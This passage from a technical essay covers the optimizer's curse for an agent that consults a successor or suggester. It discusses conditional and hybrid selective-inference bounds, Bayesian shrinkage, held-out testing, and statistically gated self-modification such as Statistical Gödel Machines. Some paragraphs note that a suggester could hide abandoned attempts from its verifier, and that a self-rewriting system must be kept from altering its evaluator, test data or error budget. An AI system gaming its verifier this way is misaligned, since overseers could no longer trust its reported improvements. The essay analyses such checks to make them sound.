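The bound is close to the uncorrected 0.53 when the winner is far ahead, but it becomes useless when the runner-up is close, because an estimate just above the cut-off suggests that the true value is low without showing how low. Andrews and colleagues cite a proof that the expected length of these intervals is infinite.

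*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a simple way to compare the two repairs. For any threshold t, an option's p-value is the chance that an option worth only t would get an estimate at least as high as that option's. Under Bonferroni, we can conclude that the winner is worth more than t if the winner's p-value is below 0.05/n. Under the conditional method, the winner's p-value must be below 0.05 times the next smallest p-value. So the conditional method is more lenient when the next smallest p-value is above 1/n, which is likely if the other options are clearly worse than t.

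The conditional method's bounds are sometimes enormously wide, but they come with a stronger guarantee. For each option, they hold in 95% of the cases in which that option wins. Simultaneous bounds are guaranteed to hold 95% of the time only on average over all possible winners. An option much worse than the others will occasionally win because of a huge error in its estimate, and its simultaneous bound will then almost always be wrong.

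To use the conditional method, the parent also has to know the runner-up's estimate and the rule that picked the winner, neither of which it needs for simultaneous bounds. Andrews and colleagues warn that choosing again based on the corrected figures would change the selection rule and require a further correction. If the successor instead calculates simultaneous bounds for all ten options and picks the option with the highest bound, no further correction is necessary.

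### Hybrid bounds

Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid of the two methods unless there is a particular reason to want the stronger guarantee. The hybrid method first calculates a very wide simultaneous interval, usually at 99.5%. It then applies the conditional method, assuming that the true value lies inside that interval, with a small adjustment for the 0.5% chance that it doesn't. The final interval can never extend beyond the first one. With ten options, the first interval extends 3.48 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so for a report of 2.18 the lower end can't fall below −1.30, however close the runner-up was.

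When one option is far ahead, the hybrid interval extends at most about 2.00 standard errors on either side, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval. Like simultaneous bounds, it guarantees coverage only on average over the possible winners.

In a 2021 draft of the paper, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey apply all these methods to an experiment on charitable giving. The experimenters sent fundraising letters in 37 versions, and the best version raised an average of $1.52 per letter:

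| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | $1.52 | $0.83 to $2.20 |
| Simultaneous | none | $0.40 to $2.63 |
| Conditional | −$7.49 | −$47.66 to $1.42 |
| Hybrid | $0.20 | $0.19 to $1.47 |

A letter can't raise a negative amount, so they cut the conditional interval off at zero. The interval before that cut shows how badly the conditional method can do when several options are close together. The hybrid interval is no wider than the uncorrected one and still excludes zero. In the 2023 version, they select neighbourhoods in 50 American commuting zones by how well children from poor families who grow up there do as adults. The average interval is 1.13 percentile points wide without correction, 3.58 with the hybrid method and 21.46 with the conditional method.

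Other researchers have had mixed results with the hybrid. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) found that its intervals were narrower on average than those from locally simultaneous inference in every setting simulated. *Valuing Winners* found the hybrid's intervals too conservative in simulations. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) objects that the hybrid requires normal errors with known or estimable covariances, and that its interval never quite returns to the ordinary one when one option stands out.

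In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) obtain the conditional guarantee by adding randomness. Their method doesn't require the data to follow a particular distribution, and they suggest using it for clinical trials and for the top-ranked models on leaderboards.

### When the parent hears only about successes

A parent with a fallback adds another selection step, because it acts only on proposals that look better than the fallback. Andrews and colleagues handle a fixed threshold by treating it as one more option, whose estimate always equals the threshold. Adding a threshold can change a conditional bound a lot. Suppose the winner's estimate is 2.18, the runner-up's is 0.5, and the successor reports only estimates above 1.5. The reporting rule raises the cut-off that the winner's estimate had to pass from 0.5 to 1.5, and the lower bound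 falls from 0.04 to −2.35.

Simultaneous bounds give the parent a weaker guarantee, that bad acceptances happen in at most 5% of consultations. The parent makes a bad acceptance only if the bound is above the fallback's value and the true value is below it, which means the bound has failed. Bad acceptances may still be a large share of all acceptances. For example, if all ten options are truly worth 0 and the fallback is worth 0.1, the parent accepts a proposal about 4% of the time, and every acceptance is bad.

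When a parent accepts many options by the same threshold, the false coverage-statement rate is the more natural guarantee because it counts only the reported intervals. *Improving the false coverage rate adjusted confidence intervals* (Frostig and Benjamini, 2025) offers improved intervals for options selected for passing a threshold in one direction.

### Searching until something passes

So far the successor has had a fixed list of options. A suggester might instead propose candidates one at a time, test each on fresh data with an ordinary 95% bound, and stop at the first one whose bound is above the fallback's value.

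If every candidate is exactly as good as the fallback, each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one has passed is 51% after 14 attempts and 95% after 59. If every candidate is one standard deviation worse than the fallback, a suggester that keeps trying will still eventually succeed, after about 245 attempts on average. The parent then receives a single option with a 95% bound above its fallback, and the report looks the same whether the suggester made one attempt or 245.

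A suggester searching for proofs can also keep trying until one passes, and as long as the theory is sound, the statement it proves will be true. But with confidence bounds, the parent needs to know how many attempts the suggester made, including abandoned ones. If the parent sets a limit of 100 attempts in advance, it can use the Bonferroni multiplier of 3.29 for each.

If there is no limit, the parent can spread the 5% over an endless series of attempts. For example, it can allow attempt k to fail with probability 0.05/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to 5% over the whole series, so the chance of *ever* reporting a false bound is at most 5%. The standard gets stricter as the search continues:

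| Attempt | Permitted chance of failure | Standard deviations subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 2.39 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 3.32 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 4.42 |

Retesting a candidate after collecting more data counts as another attempt, because the bound has another chance to be wrong. A Bayesian bound calculated from the parent's own prior doesn't require counting attempts, but it depends on that prior.

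The parent may have trouble getting an accurate count of the proposals tried. The verifier can count the proposals it receives, but the suggester may have tried hundreds of others on the same data before submitting one. The count is reliable only if the verifier holds the data and the suggester can get bounds only from the verifier.

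## Correcting the report by Bayesian shrinkage

A parent that only wants the highest expected utility needs a corrected point estimate rather than a cautious bound. Smith and Winkler propose getting one with standard Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The parent starts from what options of this kind are usually worth, and lets each estimate change that opinion only as far as the estimate's accuracy justifies.

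### The shrinkage formula

Suppose an option's true value μ is a draw from a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². The successor's estimate V equals μ plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance σ². By Bayes's theorem, once the parent has seen V, a value of μ is less plausible the larger this sum is:

(μ − m)²/(2τ²) + (V − μ)²/(2σ²)

The first term penalizes distance from the prior mean and the second penalizes distance from the estimate. The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero, which is where (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ². Solving for μ gives

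posterior mean = m + b × (V − m), with b = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The sum is quadratic in μ, so the parent's new distribution is also normal, with variance bσ², and its mean is its most plausible value.

The factor b is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between options. When the estimates are accurate, b is close to 1 and shrinkage barely changes them, but when they are very noisy, b is close to 0 and shrinkage moves them almost all the way to the prior mean.

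In the ten-option example, m is 0 and both variances are 1, so b is 1/2 and a raw estimate of 2.18 becomes 1.09. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.71, which gives a Bayesian 95% lower bound of −0.07. This is well below the uncorrected bound of 0.53 but above the simultaneous bound of −0.40.

A successor that ranks its options by posterior mean and reports the highest mean causes no expected disappointment, because posterior means are conditional expectations under the parent's own prior. The same is true of any selection rule that uses only the estimates. The reason to rank by posterior mean is that no other rule using the same estimates selects an option with a higher expected true value.

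### When shrinkage changes the ranking

If all the estimates are equally noisy and all the options have the same prior, shrinkage leaves their order alone. Unequal noise can reverse it. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the successor has studied two plans:

| Plan | Raw estimate | Error variance | b | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Radical | 3.0 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

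A successor that ranks plans by raw estimates proposes the radical plan. A parent that knows the error variance and has a fallback worth 0.8 will shrink the estimate of 3.0 to 0.6 and refuse. The parent is right to refuse, but it never hears about the familiar plan, which would have gained it 0.8.

Different prior means can also change how plans rank. If plans of some type are worth −1 on average, a raw estimate of 2.18 for one of them shrinks to −1 + 0.5 × 3.18 = 0.59, which ranks it below a plan from the ordinary group with a raw estimate of only 1.5.

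### A correction that ignores the number of options

The shrinkage formula does not depend on the number of options, so a parent that receives a report of 2.18 halves it whether the successor compared ten options or ten million. This looks wrong because the optimizer's curse gets worse with more options, and the usual frequentist corrections get larger too.

The statistician A. P. Dawid drew attention to this conflict in 1994. He argued that a Bayesian's conclusions already account for all the data, so it makes no difference whether she chose an option in advance or because its estimate was high. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, checked the claim with a simulation. Each run had ten treatments, with a prior variance of 1 and an error variance of 4, so b was 0.2. In 500 runs he picked a treatment at random, and in another 500 he picked the one with the highest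 estimate. He then fitted a line relating true values to estimates in each group, and the slopes were 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. Although the winners had higher estimates, an estimate of a given size corresponded to about the same true value, on average, in both groups.

The Bayesian correction still grows on average with the number of options, but only because the highest raw estimate tends to be higher when there are more options. With ten options in the running example, the highest raw estimate averages 2.18, and halving it removes 1.09. With 100 options, it averages 3.55, and halving it removes 1.77.

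Frequentist corrections, unlike shrinkage, are based on what would happen if the successor repeated its study with the true values held fixed. If all ten options are worth exactly 0, the highest raw estimate averages 1.54, and halving it leaves 0.77, which is still too high. Shrinkage removes the bias only on average over all the sets of true values that the prior allows, including those where one option is excellent and halving understates its value.

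So both sides are right about the averages they use. A parent needs no further correction if it trusts its prior, but if it worries that its set of options may be one of the bad ones, it needs either a frequentist guarantee or a less confident prior.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) gives one example where the Bayesian shortcut works and one where it fails. If a company tests many different product changes and launches those that pass, it needs no extra adjustment for selection, because each change has its own true value, drawn anew along with its data. If it instead tests one change many times and analyses only the tests that passed, it does need an adjustment, because it has discarded evidence about the one value it wants to know.

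### When the parent has to learn the prior

The puzzle depends on the parent knowing the prior exactly. Senn points out that this is a strong assumption. Someone who knows the mean and variance of the distribution that options come from is in the same position as someone who has already seen infinitely many of them, so nine more can't add anything.

The parent is usually unsure whether this set of options is good. A hierarchical model represents that doubt with a prior on the prior. Senn's example is a class of similar drugs whose true effects vary around an uncertain class average. The results for the other drugs then matter, because they are evidence about the class.

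In his numerical illustration, the total prior variance is 1, the error variance is 1/2 and the overall prior mean is 0. The best drug has an estimate of 3 and the others average 1. With independent drugs and a known prior, the best drug's posterior mean is 2, however many others there were. Senn's hierarchical formula gives these values instead:

| Number of other drugs | All drugs in the class equally good | Half of the prior variance within the class | Three quarters within the class |
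|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| 99 | 1.01 | 2.00 | 2.19 |

Taking the losing drugs into account changes the winner's corrected estimate in two ways. They show that this class is better than average, so the winner's estimate shrinks toward a value near 1 instead of 0. But drugs within a class differ less than drugs in general, so the estimate also shrinks by a larger fraction. In the middle column the two effects happen to cancel. In the last column the losing drugs raise the winner's corrected estimate, which ends up above 2.

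With a hierarchical prior, a parent that sees only the winner's figure needs to know how many options there were. Return to the running example, with a prior variance of 1 and an error variance of 1, but suppose that half of the prior variance is common to the whole set of options. The parent hears that the highest raw estimate was 2.18:

| Options compared | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|
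| 1 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | −0.22 |

The best of 1,000 estimates from an ordinary set would be about 4. If the best is only 2.18, the set is probably poor, and the winner is probably a poor option with a lucky error. This inference recovers much of the intuition behind the frequentist corrections. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, says a hierarchical model can partially restore that intuition, but he does not claim that one school is right and the other wrong.

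A simpler approach is empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the data for use in the ordinary formula. The estimates vary because of real differences and because of error, so the successor can subtract the error variance from the observed variance to get the prior variance. If ten estimates have a variance of 2 and the error variance is 1, the prior variance is 1 and b is 1/2. If their variance is only 1.2, the prior variance is 0.2, and the successor should keep a sixth of each estimate's distance from the average.

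Ten options are too few to estimate a variance precisely. In the running example, the observed variance falls below the error variance about 12% of the time by chance. The method then puts the prior variance at zero and gives every option the same value. The estimate is even less precise with two options. If the error variance is 1, the formula in *Valuing Winners* treats them as equal unless their estimates differ by more than 1.41. The paper lists this imprecision as the method's main limitation when there are few treatments. It also warns that shrinking toward the average can undervalue a treatment that is truly far better than the rest.

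### Who should shrink

Either the successor or the parent can apply the correction, but they should not both do so. Suppose the successor halves its estimate of 2.18 and reports 1.09. The parent has read about the optimizer's curse, assumes the figure is raw, and halves it again to 0.54. The parent has a fallback worth 0.8, so it refuses the successor's option, which it should have expected to be worth 0.29 more than the fallback.

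This mistake greatly reduces the value of consulting the successor when the fallback is mediocre. If the parent always halves a figure that the successor has already halved, it accepts only about 11% of proposals, and consulting the successor is worth about 0.12 on average, compared with 0.34 with a single correction and about 0.31 with none.

A long chain of cautious agents would compound the error, even though each could defend its discount as prudent. After a third halving, the 2.18 would fall to 0.27.

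The successor is usually better able than the parent to make the correction because it has all the estimates. It can shrink them before ranking the options, and it can learn about the prior from the estimates of the options it rejects. But the parent may have a different prior, or may doubt the successor's, and will then want to redo the correction.

### What the report should contain

To check or redo the correction, a parent needs to know the raw estimate, the error variance, the prior the successor used, and whether the successor has already applied the correction. For the running example, a usable report would be "option 4, raw estimate 2.18, error variance 1, prior mean 0 and prior variance 1, corrected value 1.09". If the parent thinks the prior variance is 2, it can calculate its own corrected value, 2/3 × 2.18 = 1.45.

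The report should also say how the errors are related. Suppose three quarters of the error variance comes from an assumption that all ten estimates share, and one quarter is specific to each option. The shared error cancels when one estimate is subtracted from another, so the differences between estimates are quite reliable, but the average of the ten is mostly shared error. The successor should therefore keep 80% of the winner's lead over the average and only about 11% of the average.

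When the estimates share an error, the losing estimates are relevant even if the prior is known. If the winner's estimate is 2.18 and all ten estimates average 0, the winner's posterior mean is 1.74. If they average 1, it is 1.06, because a high average most likely means that the shared assumption was too optimistic. A parent that wrongly treated the errors as independent would calculate 1.09 in both cases.

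If the errors are correlated, the successor should report the average of the losing estimates. If the parent is also unsure of the prior, it also needs the number and spread of those estimates. When the errors are independent and have equal variance, these few figures summarize the losing estimates completely, so even a successor that searched a million options could send a short report. If the variances differ, the successor would have to send each estimate with its error variance, or infer the prior itself and explain how.

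### Tests on real and simulated experiments

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) tested shrinkage on experiments that companies use to choose product changes. Their paper, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, is a fuller version of the 2025 paper from the technology company Meta. They simulated 10,000 experiments and kept those whose estimated effect was statistically significant. The raw estimates from these experiments were too high. When the analysis used the same prior that had generated the true effects, the shrunk estimates were right on average, however strict the significance threshold.

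Ordinary shrinkage pulled estimates down too far in three further tests, each of which broke an assumption of the prior. In the first, true effects were larger on average than the prior mean of zero. In the second, true effects had heavier tails than a normal distribution, meaning that very large effects were more common, and in the extreme case shrinkage was worse than no correction. In the third, an experiment had to succeed on two related measures, such as clicks and revenue, but the analysis used only one. A good result on clicks is extra evidence that the effect on revenue is real, so a formula that ignores it shrinks too much.

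Their remedy lets each estimate influence its own prior variance. With a prior mean of zero, they replace τ² by (V² + τ²)/4. In the running example, this turns a raw estimate of 5 into 4.33, where ordinary shrinkage would give 2.5. This helps if excellent options are more common than the normal prior implies. If the normal prior is right, part of the curse comes back, because a raw estimate of 2.18 becomes 1.29 instead of 1.09. The method also assumes normal errors. If the successor occasionally makes enormous mistakes, the parent should trust its most extreme estimates least, but this method barely shrinks them.

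The Meta researchers also tested each method's estimates against repeat results from 167 real experiments that the company had rerun on new samples. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average gap between estimate and repeat result by 12% compared with raw estimates, and the hybrid method reduced it by 21%. The 2025 paper reports that the 90% intervals had 92% coverage for the raw estimates and 91% for both kinds of shrinkage. Because the raw intervals already had about the right coverage, this comparison is better evidence about accuracy than about repairing intervals after selection.

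Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a case structured very much like the parent's problem. SAGE is a system of AI agents that rewrites the instructions for Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In each of eight cycles, the company tested up to three new versions against the current one on real users for about 48 hours. It excluded versions that did worse on safety checks, then adopted the one with the largest measured increase in users returning the next day. If no version showed an increase, it fell back on the current one.

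Seven cycles produced a winner. Multiplying their measured gains together gives an improvement of 29.4%, but each of those gains came from the test that had selected it. Zhu and colleagues therefore applied empirical Bayes. They fitted a prior to all 19 versions tested, including the losers, and found a mean effect of 1.02% with a standard deviation of 1.88%. The typical standard error was larger than that, at 3.05%, so the winners shrank a lot:

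| Cycle | Standard error | Share kept (b) | Measured gain | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 0.12 | 5.91% | 1.63% |
| 5 | 2.43% | 0.37 | 5.12% | 2.56% |
| 7 | 2.16% | 0.43 | 3.09% | 1.91% |
| 8 | 3.07% | 0.27 | 6.53% | 2.53% |

Cycle 1 had nearly twice the measured gain of cycle 7, but its corrected gain is smaller. The correction reduces the estimated improvement over all the cycles from 29.4% to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. As a check, Zhu and colleagues simulated the selection process under the fitted prior and subtracted the resulting bias from each cycle's gain, which gave an overall improvement of 11.1%.

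The 13.2% depends heavily on the prior mean. Shrinking the same seven gains toward zero, with the same values of b, would give about 7.6%. The prior mean of 1.02% is rather uncertain because it comes from 19 noisy tests, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their interval treats the fitted prior as if it were known. Versions tested in the same cycle also share a control group, so their errors are correlated, which the formula doesn't account for. It is fairly safe to conclude that the raw figure was much too high, but the size of the error is less certain.

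### Which error to correct

*Valuing Winners* distinguishes three quantities that people call the winner's curse or confuse with it. The selective curse is the winner's estimate minus the winner's true value, which is the disappointment. The global curse is the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best option. Regret is the true value of the best option minus that of the winner. It follows that

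selective curse − global curse = regret

In the ten-option example, the selective curse averages 2.18 − 1.09 = 1.09, the global curse averages 2.18 − 1.54 = 0.64, and regret averages 0.45. Shrinking the report to 1.09 makes it right for the option the parent will get, but 0.45 too low for the best option. No single figure can be right for both unless the successor always finds the best option. A parent comparing a proposal with its fallback needs the estimate for the option it will get, while one deciding whether a better search is worthwhile may want to know how good the best option is.

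The paper's simulations show that the best correction depends on whether the aim is low bias, low squared error or low regret. When two treatments were nearly equal, cross-fitting, which picks a winner on each half of the data and values it on the other half, gave the least biased estimates of the winner's value. When the treatments were far apart, the raw estimate needed no correction. The paper also simulated a commercial testing platform with two to ten treatments, where 82% of treatments had no effect. Shrinkage had the smallest average squared error when there were few treatments, but methods that estimate the bias by resampling the data did better as the number grew. Choosing by the raw estimates gave the lowest regret throughout.

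The correction did not reduce regret because it left the ranking, and therefore the choice, unchanged. This result would not carry over to a successor whose estimates differ greatly in accuracy, as they do for the familiar and radical plans.

### The objection that nobody has the right prior

Shrinkage needs a prior, and a parent facing an unusual decision may have no sound way to choose one. Christian Smith (not the Smith of Smith and Winkler) raises this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay that draws many of its examples from comparisons of charities. A wrong-way reduction replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is no easier to solve. Here the messy problem is how far to trust an estimate, and the tidy one is to find the variance of true values. Smith would like people to be more reluctant to put numbers on deep uncertainty.

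Senn (2012) sharpens the objection in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*. A prior that looks vague about one drug's effect still implies exact claims about the whole population of drugs. Checking those claims would require knowing the true effects of dozens of drugs, perhaps thousands. He calls such priors "infinitely informative about themselves". Adding another level to the model helps, but he cites the statistician Jack Good's warning that doing this honestly is harder than many people suppose.

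How much damage a wrong prior does depends on the fallback. In the next table, the true prior variance and the error variance are both 1. The parent assumes some other prior variance, corrects each report accordingly, and accepts if the result is above its fallback. The last two columns show what it gains on average from consulting the successor:

| Assumed prior variance | Share of estimate kept | Average corrected report | Gain, fallback 0.8 | Gain, fallback 1.5 |
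|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.09 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.45 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.74 | 0.32 | −0.10 |
| no correction | 1.00 | 2.18 | 0.31 | −0.21 |

With the better fallback, correcting with a prior variance four times too large still halves the loss from taking reports at face value. But if the parent has the worse fallback and uses a variance four times too small, it loses almost all the value the successor could add and would do much better with no correction. The parent doesn't need to know the variance precisely, though, because it loses at most 0.08 here from an error of a factor of two in either direction.

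Someone who refuses to choose a prior and acts on the raw estimates is still, in effect, using an extremely wide prior. Under that prior, an option worth a million is as plausible as an option worth 1, which hardly anyone believes about a real decision.

Another reply is that shrinkage can be justified without a prior. The statistician Charles Stein discovered in the 1950s that when someone estimates three or more quantities at once, the raw estimates are not the best available. The James–Stein estimator multiplies every estimate by a factor calculated from the data. For n options with error variance σ², the factor is

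1 − (n − 2)σ² ÷ (sum of the squared estimates)

The blog post *Stein's Paradox* explains that this estimator has a lower expected squared error than the raw estimates whatever the true values are, although the advantage disappears as the true values get very far from zero. In the ten-option example, the factor averages exactly 1/2, which equals the ideal b, even though the formula doesn't use the prior variance. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson report in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* that many statisticians consider the discovery fundamentally important.

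Stein's guarantee applies to the total error over all the options, but the parent will get only one of them. If one option is worth 5 and nine are worth 0, the successor will almost always pick the right one, and its raw estimate of that option's value will be about right. The James–Stein estimate for that option will average only about 3.8, so the correction makes the estimate that matters to the parent less accurate while improving the other nine.

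Smith's objection is strongest for a single decision unlike any before it, where there are few comparable options to learn from and the error variance is itself a guess. Even then, the parent can ask which priors would change its decision. Suppose it hears a raw estimate of 2.18 and its prior mean is 0. With a fallback worth 0.8, it should accept if b is above 0.37, which means that the variance of real differences between options is at least 0.58 times the error variance. With a fallback worth 1.5, that variance must be at least 2.2 times the error variance. A parent that can't name a prior variance may still be fairly sure whether it is above or below such a threshold.

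## Testing the selected option on fresh evidence

A parent with no prior to shrink toward can ask for a second estimate of the selected option, from data that wasn't used to select it. This second estimate is right on average, no matter how many options the successor compared.

Suppose each option has two unbiased estimates, A and B, with independent errors. The successor picks s, the option with the highest A estimate, and reports its B estimate. If option 4 wins on A, its A error is probably positive, but its B error still averages zero. The same is true of every other option that could have won. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds up these cases, weighted by their probabilities:

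E[V_B(s) − μ(s)] = Σ P(s = i) × E[V_B(i) − μ(i)] = 0

This argument treats the true values as fixed, so it requires no prior. If all ten options in the running example are worth exactly 0, the winner's estimate is still too high by 0.77 on average after shrinkage, but the held-out estimate averages 0. The parent also doesn't need to know how the successor chose, as long as the successor never looked at B.

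### The cost of splitting the data

In the ten-option example, suppose the successor splits its data on each option into two halves. The error variance in each half is then 2 instead of 1. The successor chooses with noisier estimates, so the selected option's average true value falls from 1.09 to 0.89. The held-out estimate also averages 0.89, but it has a standard error of 1.41. Unequal splits give other combinations:

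| Share of data used for choosing | Average true value of the choice | Standard error of the held-out estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| 80% | 1.03 | 2.24 |
| 90% | 1.06 | 3.16 |

An unbiased estimate can still mislead a parent that acts only when the estimate is high. With an even split and a fallback worth 1.5, a parent that accepts whenever the held-out estimate is above 1.5 loses about 0.04 per consultation on average, compared with 0.21 if it trusts raw reports. It still loses because it accepts more often when the held-out error is positive. A parent with a prior could shrink the held-out estimate, but it would do better not to split the data.

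A parent without a prior can instead accept a proposal only when a lower bound on its value exceeds the value of the fallback. The ordinary 95% bound needs no correction for the ten options, because the successor fixed its choice before anyone looked at the held-out half of the data. With a fallback worth 0.8, the parent accepts about 9% of proposals and gains about 0.08 per consultation. The simultaneous bounds did about equally well, so splitting the data has no advantage in this example.

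Splitting does badly here because the successor spends half its effort on second estimates for all ten options and then uses only one of them. If it can choose before collecting the fresh data, it can spend that whole half on the selected option, which reduces the held-out standard error from 1.41 to 0.45. With the same 95% rule and a fallback worth 0.8, the parent then accepts about 26% of proposals and gains about 0.28. With a fallback worth 1.5, it gains about 0.07, which is more than the 0.04 that the best possible rule gets from ten equal studies. So if the parent can still order new tests, it should order them for the selected option.

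### Cross-validation and the double estimator

Cross-validation uses every observation both to choose options and to check them, but never to check an option that the observation helped choose. The successor divides its data into K equal parts, called folds. It sets one fold aside, picks an option using the others, and estimates that option's value on the fold set aside. It does this once for each fold and averages the K estimates.

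This average slightly underestimates the value of an option chosen using all the data, because each round uses only part of the data to choose. In the running example, the average is 0.89 with two folds, 1.03 with five and 1.06 with ten, while the option chosen using all the data is worth 1.09. Different rounds may also choose different options, and the average then estimates the value of the successor's selection method rather than of any one option.

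Cross-validation does not protect against the optimizer's curse if the successor calculates a cross-validated score for each option and reports the highest. Those scores are noisy estimates, so the highest tends to be too high. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes this way of choosing and reporting a score as the most common procedure in machine learning.

The reinforcement-learning researcher Hado van Hasselt studied the related problem of estimating the value of the *best* option. His double estimator selects an option using one set of data and estimates its value using another. The estimate is right on average for the selected option, but that option can't be worth more than the best one, so the double estimator underestimates the best option's value by the average regret. In the running example, the ordinary highest estimate is on average 0.64 above the best option's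 value, and the double estimator with an even split of the data is on average 0.65 below it.

Van Hasselt used the idea to correct Q-learning, an algorithm that learns how good each action is in each situation. It repeatedly updates its estimates using the highest estimate for the next situation, so errors from the optimizer's curse carry over into later estimates. His Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, picks the action with one and takes its value from the other. In his experiments, it converged faster than Q-learning. He also found that no form of cross-validation was best in every case, and that even the usual five or ten folds could give poor estimates.

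### An acceptance procedure

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses held-out evaluation in a complete rule for replacing one policy with another. The user chooses a minimum performance, usually an estimate of how well the current policy does, and a tolerated error rate, such as 5%. The data record the situations, actions and rewards in past episodes under known policies.

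The algorithm puts a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set, which makes the search worse but the test more powerful. It uses the training set to choose a single candidate policy. Among the policies it predicts will pass the test, it picks the one with the highest predicted performance. If it predicts that none will pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted lower bound.

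The algorithm then uses the test set to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's performance. The candidate has never run, so the algorithm reweights the old episodes. For example, if an episode has two actions and the candidate is twice as likely as the old policy to take each one, that episode counts four times. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place.

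Thomas and colleagues tried three kinds of bound. One makes no false assumptions but is very cautious. In Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to get out of a valley, the algorithms using this bound never changed the policy with 50 episodes, but they did with 900. With a bound based on resampling the data, they could certify improvements with as few as 50 episodes, although the error rate can exceed the stated one. Across Mountain Car, a small grid puzzle and a simulation built from a large company's advertising data, the algorithms wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, while the permitted rate was 5%.

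The experiments on repeated improvement used a version that keeps old test data after accepting a policy. Later candidates then depend partly on data that will be used to judge them, so the strict guarantee no longer applies. Thomas and colleagues judged the resulting bias small and the extra data worth it. A stricter version discards the test set after each acceptance, but the chance of at least one bad acceptance can still grow over many rounds. The paper put that chance at no more than twice the single-round rate. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to k times the rate after k rounds. At 5% per round, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and so provides no guarantee.

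*CSPI-MT* (2024) points out that when the data are noisy and only one candidate is tested, it often fails and the policy never changes. It instead tests several candidates on the held-out data with simultaneous bounds. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) also uses held-out data, but tests candidates in turn for a provable improvement over the baseline policy.

### Statistical tests in place of proofs

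The suggester-verifier agent accepts a change to itself only with a proof. The proofs that a Gödel machine needs are very hard to find for a learning system whose performance people can only measure, so *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test on fresh data. It accepts a rewrite if the evidence for an improvement is strong enough, with a known risk of being wrong.

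The system first freezes the candidate, the incumbent and the scoring rule. It then reserves part of a fixed error budget for the test, collects fresh paired results, and installs the candidate only if it passes. A failed attempt also uses up its share of the budget. As with an endless series of confidence bounds, if the shares add up to 5%, the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%.

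One of their tests keeps a running score that works like a gambler's wealth. In a simple version, the score starts at 1, and the verifier multiplies it by 1.5 when only the candidate answers a test question correctly and by 0.5 when only the incumbent does. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, this is at best a fair gamble, so the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The verifier can therefore check the score after every question and stop as soon as it reaches 20, which can happen after eight straight wins. If the verifier divides the budget by the same schedule as for those bounds, the tenth attempt needs a score of 2,200, or 19 straight wins.

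The rewritable part of the system must not be able to change the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget. This restricts self-modification considerably. A certificate from the current verifier can't authorize a new verifier, so the method doesn't resolve how a system could justify replacing its own verifier, which is the question that made the Löbian obstacle important.

Wu and colleagues first tested the method on a program that chooses settings for numerical integration, where they could calculate each change's true value. In one version of the task, a rule that adopted any change that did better on eight trial problems accepted at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The statistical gate accepted none and ended with a slightly higher success rate, 77.7% against 75.8%, but needed about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each change at the 5% level, with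 no overall error budget, did just as well with fewer evaluations. In a synthetic experiment, the overall budget did reduce errors, but almost all the errors it prevented were adoptions of changes that had no effect, and it lowered the system's final performance.

They also ran the full procedure on an image classifier, with two attempts. Each time, the system trained three versions of the incumbent and chose the one with the best accuracy on development data. It then compared the chosen version with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from separate data:

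| Attempt | Gain on development data | Gain on fresh data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.69 points | 11.95 points | accept |
| 2 | 0.43 points | −0.02 points | reject |

On a final audit set, the rejected version was only 0.04 points better than its parent, which confirmed the fresh test's finding that the apparent gain of 0.43 was unreliable. But two attempts are too few to establish a long-run error rate. The revised paper also treats its earlier learning experiments as exploratory because their certificates are invalid.

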